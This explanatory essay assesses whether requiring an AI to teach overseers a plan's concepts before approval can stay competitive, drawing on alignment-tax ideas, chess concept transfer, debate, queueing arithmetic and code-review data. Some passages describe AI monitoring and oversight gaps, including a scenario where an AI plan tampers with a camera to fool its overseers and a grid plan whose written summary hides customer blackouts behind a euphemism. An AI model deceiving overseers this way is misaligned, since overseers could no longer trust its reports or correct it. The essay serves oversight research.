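# Whether teach-then-approve oversight of AI plans can keep pace with competitive deployment

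## What is teach-then-approve oversight, and what would keeping pace mean?

Teach-then-approve oversight is a rule that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposing a plan to teach its human overseers the concepts the plan depends on before they may approve it. An *overseer* is a person with the authority to approve or reject the plan before it starts. A *concept* is an idea the overseer must grasp in order to predict what the plan will do and judge whether that is desirable. The *delay* is the calendar time that teaching adds before a plan can start. Companies that build and use AI compete with one another, so the delay may determine whether anyone adopts the rule.

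The rule responds to a practical difficulty with AI agents, systems that plan and then act through software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts in its companion report on agents that people cannot approve every action when agents take long chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the agent's next action, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one of the available tools. But reviewers still have to understand the plans. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

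### One plan, from proposal to decision

In an invented example, a regional grid operator uses an AI to improve the rules that control its power stations and batteries. The AI proposes switching off two gas turbines every night and using batteries to hold the grid's frequency steady instead. The operator's engineers have always judged such changes by the amount of heavy spinning machinery on the grid, because its momentum slows any sudden swing in frequency. By that measure, the plan looks reckless. The AI's case for the plan rests on a measure the engineers have never seen, which might be called the interaction margin. It is how far the batteries' controllers are from amplifying one another's corrections. A disturbance dies away while the margin is wide, but if the margin gets too narrow, each controller's correction triggers a bigger one elsewhere and the disturbance grows.

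Once the AI has proposed a measure, the next step is to find out what the overseer does not know. She is a senior control engineer who knows how a single controller can overcorrect, but she does not know that many individually well-behaved controllers can together destabilise a grid. The AI has to teach her only this last point, which is much less than the mathematics behind the measure.

The AI then gives the lesson. It might start with a toy grid of two batteries, let her adjust them until the frequency starts to swing, and work up to the real network. Perhaps the closest published proposal for this step is *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a language model track what its user knows and misunderstands over many turns of conversation, and use this to choose what to explain next. The proposal draws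 on an old idea from psychology, that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but achievable with guidance. There is some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated them. Commercial tools are more modest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one mode that explains its work as it goes and another that asks the developer to write small pieces of the program. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, nobody has yet evaluated whether such modes close the gap in comprehension.

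The overseer then takes a test, because a person can sit through a lesson without learning anything. She gets ten situations that did not appear in the teaching and predicts what the grid will do under the new rules before a simulator runs each one. In one of them, the main transmission line is out for repair. She predicts that the interaction margin will shrink, and the simulation confirms this. It also shows that the plan responds by cutting the supply to an industrial estate within a second, which the written plan described as "automatic load adjustment".

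She can now approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes. Here she asks for one turbine to stay on whenever the line is out. If the revised plan relies on another unfamiliar idea, the teaching starts again. No part of the plan may begin before she has decided. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible step is notifying people who no longer have any control.

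Some people already follow a small version of the rule by choice. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

### Quicker ways to approve

The overseer could have read a one-page summary and learned, correctly, that the plan saves fuel, keeps frequency within limits and adjusts load automatically. A summary takes minutes to read, and it may be all an expert needs for a plan built from familiar ideas. But it leaves out details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. People still seem to rely on outlines. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them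 at the researchers' own company, and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight of their coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on those interviews, report that developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

She could also have approved the change because the AI's last fifty rule changes had worked. The Singapore Consensus endorses a form of this, with looser approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, and it is hard to object to for routine work. But a track record is a weaker guide to a plan that works by a new mechanism, or to the first night with the main line down. People can also rely on a track record in place of understanding without noticing. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of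 programmers using the assistant GitHub Copilot on existing code, found that participants could score well on the tests while showing limited understanding of the code that passed them.

She could instead have left the judging to another AI, which is the most serious rival to teaching because it might remove the human bottleneck. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and estimates from four such games how the overseer's chance of success depends on the capabilities of both. It also analyses a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Such a chain would not require her to learn what an interaction margin is, but whether it works depends on the size of the capability gap between each checker and the model it checks.

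In a variant called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge still decides who won. In theory, a judge who can do only easy computations can assess answers to far harder ones, provided each step of the argument is easy to check. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computation is an AI's main advantage over people. They think the advantage is more likely to be facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. If they are right, debate saves less than it seems to, because a judge who doesn't know about the interaction margin must either be taught about it during the argument or guess.

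Wrong verdicts can also lead a learner to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues study debate as a training method in which the debaters learn the truth only through the judge's verdicts. They show that for any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best (deterministic) learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but on which *k* corrupted verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from *k* corrupted ones, the excess of mistakes over *k* becomes negligible in the long run. This is a worst-case result about training, and it does not establish how often a judge would be wrong about a single plan.

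What these shortcuts have in common is that the overseer may approve something other than what will happen. Approval is a verdict on consequences, and she can only pass it on the consequences she foresees. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a related point into the mathematics of learning from human feedback: to interpret an evaluator's feedback, one has to model what the evaluator believes the AI is doing. An engineer who reads "automatic load adjustment" and pictures a few water heaters switching off has consented to the water heaters. She has not consented to a blacked-out industrial estate, even though her signature authorises it. No one need have lied to her, and more careful reading might not have helped, because without the concept she had no reason to ask what happens when the line is down. (The same gap worries the research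 group ARC in its report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which considers plans that exploit physics no human understands.)

This assumes that the AI teaches honestly and that an overseer who passes the test can predict the plan. Both are large assumptions. Kim and colleagues say that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for high-stakes work with a deceptive one. But the time teaching takes can be considered separately, because its vulnerability to deception hardly matters in practice if even honest, effective teaching is too slow to use. If such teaching is fast enough, that vulnerability still needs to be addressed.

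### What kind of cost teaching is

Researchers use *alignment tax* to mean what developers give up by making an AI do what people want, compared with building an unaligned one. According to the entry on the term on the forum LessWrong, this can include developers' time, computing power and performance as well as money. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness.

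Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, distinguishes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system. He suggests measuring it by the extra computing needed to match that system's performance, so a model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment work. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, he guessed that this was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a raw model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike's team later reduced it to three by reusing data and code.

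Teaching looks most like Leike's time tax, but that tax delays a developer once per model, whereas overseers need teaching whenever a plan uses a concept they lack. If the time tax were three months, for example, it would come to about two hours per plan over a thousand plans and about thirteen minutes per plan over ten thousand. If one plan in ten required a two-day lesson, a thousand plans would need 200 days of lessons and ten thousand would need 2,000. Several overseers can study at once, which shortens the calendar time but not the total. The total falls only if lessons get shorter or new concepts get rarer, for instance because what overseers learned for one plan applies to later ones.

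How much such a cost matters depends on the competition. A safety method is *competitive* if it costs little enough that those who skip it cannot drive out those who use it. Kokotajlo (2020) splits this idea into three in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready no later than its rivals, or not much later. In one of his scenarios, the first AI past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build loses. In another, AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, so the date hardly matters, and cost and performance decide nearly everything.

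Teaching can reduce any of the three kinds of competitiveness. If the plans are for building the next AI, teaching delays its completion and makes the developer less date-competitive. If a finished AI is making plans for a customer, teaching slows its work, and Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance. The overseers' hours add to running costs in both cases. The tolerable delay therefore varies with the situation. A hundred days could be fatal in Kokotajlo's first scenario but hardly matter in his second.

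### Three tests of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and an organisation may manage one without the others.

**Delay to one plan.** Whether a lesson takes too long depends on how long the plan stays useful. If the grid engineer needs four days to learn about interaction margins, and the new rules will run for years, the delay is trivial. If a cable has just failed and the AI proposes rerouting power within the next ninety seconds, there is no time for a lesson.

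**Throughput** is the number of plans that a group of overseers can properly judge in a given time. Suppose the grid operator's overseers can judge five plans a week and the AI produces eight. After a year, about 150 plans are waiting, and a new one will wait about seven months even if its own lesson takes only an afternoon. Software teams already have a similar problem. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reported that coding agents wrote code faster than developers could understand it and that review could not keep up. Under pressure to deliver, some accepted code they knew they did not understand and put off learning how it worked. No rule required them to understand the code first, so their experience shows the pressure that such a rule would have to withstand.

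A competitor may win business by skipping the lessons. A grid operator with a regional monopoly can spend four days on them without losing business to a rival. A firm that trades stored electricity against other firms may lose a contract in those four days, even if its plan would still have worked. Leike's view was that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces common standards. He adds that even without rivals, each day of delay loses revenue if customers would have paid to use the unaligned model.

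Different remedies help on different tests. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes between reducing an alignment tax and finding ways to pay it, and the EA Forum entry on alignment tax counts coordination among competitors as one way to pay. Faster teaching reduces the tax and helps on all three tests. An agreement that every competitor will teach before approving would leave delays and queues unchanged. It would help only on the third test, because no rival would skip the teaching.

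## How costly is it to teach people what an AI knows?

The grid engineer's four-day lesson was hypothetical. Real figures are scarce because few researchers have tried to teach people something that an AI knows and people do not. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of a 2023 preprint, describes the most thorough attempt, from finding a concept inside the program to testing whether a grandmaster had learned it.

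### Teaching grandmasters new chess

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play, and its neural network converts every position it considers into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it had examined and rated lower. They then looked for a vector *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

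minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's numbers for the position at step *t* on the preferred line and on the worse one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping it small sets most of the entries to zero, which removes whatever is not needed for the concept. When AlphaZero's plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

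This search yields far more concepts than anyone could teach, and some of them are old ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on a machine before showing any to people. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

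The filters also threw out ideas that people already had, so we can't conclude that 98 percent of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable. But the researchers could discard a concept that was hard to teach and use another, while an overseer has to learn whatever the plan depends on, including concepts that these filters would have rejected.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. First they solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, so they had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common.

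One puzzle illustrates the difficulty. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which later let White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, even though the researchers could not say exactly what its examples had in common.

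The journal version gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues put the fourth grandmaster's final score at 44 percent (7 out of 16). The journal's table still lists his gain as 6 points, which fits 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15. The discrepancy is small, though not compared with his improvement, which was also small.

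Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 percent) after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Any improvement is impressive, because people have studied chess for centuries and these four know it about as well as anyone alive. But they still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson. If the grid engineer did no better on her ten test situations, nobody should let her approve the plan. Her task is easier than theirs, though, because they had to find AlphaZero's move themselves, while she has the plan in front of her and has to predict what it will do.

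The study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from practice. The researchers split the puzzles randomly between the first and last phases, but with a dozen puzzles per person, one set could still have been easier by chance. They also note that the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept. Because the players' time was limited, the scores show what a lesson of fixed length achieved, not how long it would take to bring a grandmaster to 90 percent or whether that is possible. The players also didn't have to approve anything, wrong answers had no consequences, and nobody was waiting for their answers.

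### Do more capable models teach better?

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. A language model can also explain its reasoning and answer questions, which should make teaching faster if it explains well.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues tested this with 118 participants in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025). Each participant first discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then had to implement a solution without the model. The second phase shows what the participant has learned, like the test the overseer takes after her lesson.

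Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to produce better results, but the relationship was inconsistent, and some models were far off the trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct ability that developers would have to optimise for specifically. If so, teaching will not automatically take less time as models improve. A developer that trains mainly for better plans could end up with a model whose plans draw on more and more unfamiliar ideas but whose explanations have hardly improved. Lessons would then get longer with each generation, although this is a possibility rather than a measured trend.

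One way to optimise for teaching would be the tailored teaching that Kim and colleagues propose, which they call *agentic interpretability*. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. If it found that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, it would coin a name for a new concept, design puzzles around it and answer the player's questions. The new name matters because a learner who hears a new idea described in existing terms may mistake it for an old one.

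The chess tutor is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues expect such a method to be hard to evaluate. The learner's replies help determine what the model explains next, so two people with the same training can have different lessons, and a small change in wording can change the model's answer. A developer trying to cut a four-day lesson to two days would have to test both versions on many people to find out whether the change had succeeded. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could, to some extent, stand in for some of the learners.

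Their reservations about high-stakes use also apply to a model that does not deceive anyone. A lesson that focuses on what the learner seems to be missing is quick because it leaves things out, and these may include something important that neither side thought to raise. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, and they think methods that examine a model's internal workings directly may suit safety-critical work better. An overseer reviewing a dangerous plan might want both a lesson and an inspection, and would have to wait for both.

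### The 722 manuscripts

Outside of experiments, mathematicians are now finding out what it takes to absorb an AI's ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

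People have taken much longer. In the best-documented case, GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, proved a conjecture on 27 September. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting that proof as fast as they could. They had not yet posted their paper when OpenAI's October release appeared with a proof of the same conjecture. Kogler uploaded the paper four hours later and considers it much the better version. Some of the ten days went on writing, so understanding one proof in their own field took the two specialists at most twenty working days between them.

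Other results take longer than ten days to understand. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, more than seven weeks after the release, the number theorist Dongryul Kim did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. But the proof had already made his work easier by sparing him some technical difficulties.

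At the other extreme, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a curved space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. His response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments that went online within two days of the release. Recognising a technique gives the reader somewhere to start, though not an understanding of the whole proof. The effort needed to teach an idea seems to depend largely on how much of it the learner already knows.

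How long it takes to learn a result also depends on how clearly it is written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) includes a mathematician's account of a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and thought it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. This is a reason not to treat these cases as estimates of how long teaching would take. The manuscripts are proofs, with no means of adapting to readers or testing their understanding, and a model that taught well could presumably have saved Kogler some of his ten days. But Kogler was a specialist reading in his own field, and many overseers will have to learn ideas from outside theirs. The evidence consists of a few people's accounts in the press and supports only a range of days to months.

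### Accepting a result before understanding it

Mathematicians can sometimes accept a proof before understanding it if a computer has checked it. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person or an AI writes the theorem in Lean, then writes the proof as a program. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the argument. A mathematician who trusts the checker needs to understand only what the theorem states, and can learn the concepts in the proof later or not at all.

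A proof can be formalised even if no one person fully understands it. In November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of this theorem fills tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had ever fully understood it. Formalisation is also getting faster. Anthropic announced in September that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November its researchers put the time at 30 hours. There is no sign that mathematicians' learning has sped up similarly.

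Only some of the October results came with this kind of guarantee. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of them, while Quanta Magazine reports formal proofs for about a third. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

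Even with a certificate, only a person who understands the theorem can check that Lean verified the right statement. Lean verifies the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. There had already been a related mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works was studying a different argument.

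Overseers of plans could use the same shortcut for consequences they can specify in advance. Suppose the grid operator's AI supplied a machine-checked proof that its new rules keep the frequency within limits. The engineer could accept the proof without learning about the interaction margin. But the proof would also be valid for the version that blacks out an industrial estate, since cutting off a large customer is one way to keep the frequency within limits. To catch that, she would have to add the condition that no customer loses supply. She can state this condition in terms she already knows, so for this consequence a proof could replace a lesson. However, a plan also has effects that she would not think to specify, and the proof would not cover them. The proof would also be about a mathematical model of the grid, not the grid itself. Formal checking therefore seems most useful where people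 can state everything they want beforehand and the model is good. Plans built on new concepts will often meet neither condition.

### Could the lesson cost more than the model?

So far this section has considered how much of people's time the teaching takes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) raises a different worry, that an AI might not have the resources to prepare the lesson.

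The running example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People judge the AI's plans by what the camera will show. The AI might find a plan that removes the diamond and tampers with the camera, perhaps by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. People would approve the plan because the camera would show a diamond. In one strategy the paper considers, which is close to teach-then-approve oversight, AI assistants help people understand the world better until they can recognise such tricks. The paper calls this "doing science", a term that covers all the ordinary ways people learn, including reading, arguing and experimenting. The paper assumes that the assistants are honest and work as well as their resources allow.

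Christiano, Cotra and Xu then give a counterexample under the heading "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little in whatever direction reduces its errors, whether or not anyone can understand the result. Science improves people's picture of the world through changes that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to take the same effort to reach the same knowledge. They ask the reader to compare training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts how proteins fold, with training a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well take far more computation to train. Similarly, an assistant able to teach people everything the vault AI knows might take much more computation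 to train than the vault AI did. A developer with only a little extra computation available would have to stop the teaching early, possibly before it reached the fact about transistors.

The argument is weaker than it may sound, partly because Christiano, Cotra and Xu are looking for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to describe something that could happen, however unlikely. They call this one plausible, but in a footnote they qualify that to superficially plausible. They add that groups of people doing science may be able to learn anything that gradient descent can, though they do not see how anyone would show this.

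Learning something from someone who already knows it can also be much faster than discovering it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* acknowledges that once a trained model exists, people can study how it makes its predictions instead of repeating the discovery. It compares this to aliens handing humanity the code of the simulation it lives in. Working out the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, while matching the code to familiar things might take only a few. Even a few years would be too long a delay for almost any plan. The chess study found a large saving in training when one machine taught another. Training the weaker version of AlphaZero for 50 passes over a small set of examples taught it the concept as well as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training would have. But the pupil was another neural network, which learned by gradient descent, so the result is weak evidence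 of how much time teaching would save people.

Computation is a different quantity from the overseer's time. A developer pays to train a good teacher once and can speed up the training by buying more chips, so the expense is mostly a development tax in Leike's sense. A teacher that cost ten times as much to train as the planning AI might still explain the interaction margin in an afternoon, while one that was cheap to train might take months. Whether the counterexample is right therefore doesn't settle how long the lessons would be.

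To oversee a single plan, an overseer does not need to know everything the model knows. The grid engineer needed only one fact about how controllers interact. Since the AI is assumed to be honest, it can tell her which of its ideas the plan relies on and answer her direct questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about making such answers trustworthy. Someone who asks whether the diamond is still in the vault and gets an honest "no" can reject the plan without learning anything about transistors. The more of a plan's consequences an AI can translate into terms the overseer already uses, the less it has to teach. It still has to teach her what she would not think to ask about and what she could not evaluate if she were told.

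This reply reduces the teaching needed for a typical plan but not for the worst one. If a plan depends on knowledge that people cannot learn with a tolerable amount of effort, the overseer will fail her test even if she needs to learn nothing else. The rule then requires her to refuse approval, however good the plan is. Anyone who follows the rule loses the plan's whole value, while a rival that skips the teaching keeps it.

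## How much delay would teaching add to a stream of plans?

Suppose an AI needs ten days to draft a plan and carry it out, and the overseer needs five days of lessons before she can approve it. The plan takes 15 days, or 1.5 times as long as it would without the lessons. If a better AI does its part in one day and the overseer learns no faster, the plan takes six days, or six times as long as it would without the lessons. The lessons add five days in both cases, but a rival that skips them would finish in two thirds of the time with the first AI and one sixth of the time with the second.

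More generally, if the AI's part originally takes *W* days, the AI becomes *s* times faster, and the lesson takes *L* days, teaching multiplies the length of the plan by

1 + *sL* / *W*

The second term grows in proportion to the AI's speed. Computer scientists call the underlying pattern Amdahl's law, which *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, 2026) applies to organisations. When some steps of a process speed up, the remaining steps limit the overall pace. In the example, an AI that works ten times faster makes the whole process only 2.5 times faster, cutting it from 15 days to six. Even an AI that worked instantly would make it only three times faster, and saving any more time would require a shorter lesson.

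Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code has grown. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Teaching is the main source of delay only if no other step in the plan takes longer. A clinical trial takes years however quickly an AI designs it, so a five-day lesson hardly changes its end date. Teaching adds the most delay, relative to a plan's length, when the plan consists almost entirely of thinking and computing, as with changes to software or experiments on AI models.

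### When plans queue

An overseer who has 30 hours a week for lessons and needs 20 hours for each plan can clear 1.5 plans a week. If two plans arrive each week, the backlog grows by half a plan a week. Hiring a second overseer doubles the throughput if one person's approval is enough, but if both must approve every plan, both must take every lesson and the throughput stays at 1.5 plans a week.

Plans can also wait a long time when the overseer has enough hours on average, because several may arrive together. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, plans arrive at random and lessons vary widely in length. The average wait before a lesson starts is then

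average lesson × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of the overseer's available hours that lessons take up. A 20-hour lesson fills two thirds of her week. If 1.2 plans arrive per week, *ρ* is 80 percent and the average wait is nearly three weeks. At 95 percent, it is nearly 13 weeks. To keep the average wait under a week, the organisation would have to leave about 40 percent of her teaching hours free. A manager under pressure to cut costs may see those hours as waste, although they are what keeps the queue short.

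### Thirty thousand agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to figures the company released that September. If, purely for illustration, each agent produced one plan a day and each plan required two hours of teaching, the lessons would take 60,000 hours a day. That would be full-time work for 10,000 overseers, each spending six hours a day in lessons.

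Both assumptions could be far off. Many agents may be working on parts of the same plan, and much of what they do is probably routine. If only one agent in a hundred produced a plan that needed a lesson each day, 100 overseers would be enough. At one in a thousand, ten would be enough, or 100 if lessons took 20 hours instead of two. The number of agents is therefore little help in judging whether teaching is practical unless we also know how many plans depend on something new. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not show whether people can oversee AI research as it accelerates, and proposes metrics for tracking this.

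Anthropic's own monitoring uses very little human time. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed in August. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

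If each of those 50 cases required a 20-hour lesson, 33 overseers could handle them, and a large AI company could presumably afford that many. But the cases reach people only after the agents have acted. The system also looks for threats, and a plan can depend on an unfamiliar concept without looking threatening. The grid operator's plan to switch off its turbines would have looked like ordinary engineering, including the "automatic load adjustment".

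### Teaching while the AI drafts

Starting the lessons before the AI finishes drafting removes some of the delay. Suppose that, of the ten days in the first example, the AI spends six drafting the plan and four carrying it out. By the end of the first day, it has determined that the plan will depend on the interaction margin. The overseer can take her five days of lessons while the AI works out the details, and both finish on the sixth day, so the lessons add nothing to the schedule. She still has to study the final draft, since the AI may have added the part about the industrial estate last.

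The faster AI drafts the plan in only 0.6 days, so teaching during drafting can save at most that much, and the plan still takes at least 5.4 days instead of six. Teaching during execution would save more, but the rule forbids it.

Starting lessons early doesn't increase throughput either, because the overseer still spends 20 hours on each plan. She may even get through fewer plans, since the AI could abandon a draft after she has taken the lesson on it. If that happens to one draft in three, she spends 30 hours on lessons for every plan that reaches a decision, and her throughput falls from 1.5 plans a week to one.

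How much a delay matters also depends on whether the AI has anything else to do in the meantime. If twenty plans are independent and twenty overseers are free, all the lessons can happen in the same five days. But in research, one experiment often determines what the next should be. If each of twenty plans depends on the results of the one before and needs its own five-day lesson, teaching adds 100 days, the same delay that loses the race in Kokotajlo's first scenario. Extra overseers can't reduce this total, but it would be smaller if some of the later plans used concepts from the earlier ones.

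### Code review under a mandate to double output

Nobody appears to have run teach-then-approve oversight on a real stream of plans. The nearest field evidence comes from code review. Developers submit proposed software changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues can inspect before the changes join the main version of the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared this with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

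Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this reflects changes across the whole company, and developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which is more cautious, is that using AI raised output 1.46-fold. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

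The reviewers had to deal with the full increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
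| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The number of reviewers grew only slightly less, so each reviewer did about as much substantive reviewing as before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so the figures don't show how much attention reviewers paid.

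If the company had insisted on keeping written comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and its reviewers could not have written more than they did, its volume could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. This rough calculation suggests how much even a rule much weaker than teach-then-approve might have limited growth.

Pull requests that still got a substantive human review took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours, then fell because more of them bypassed substantive human review.

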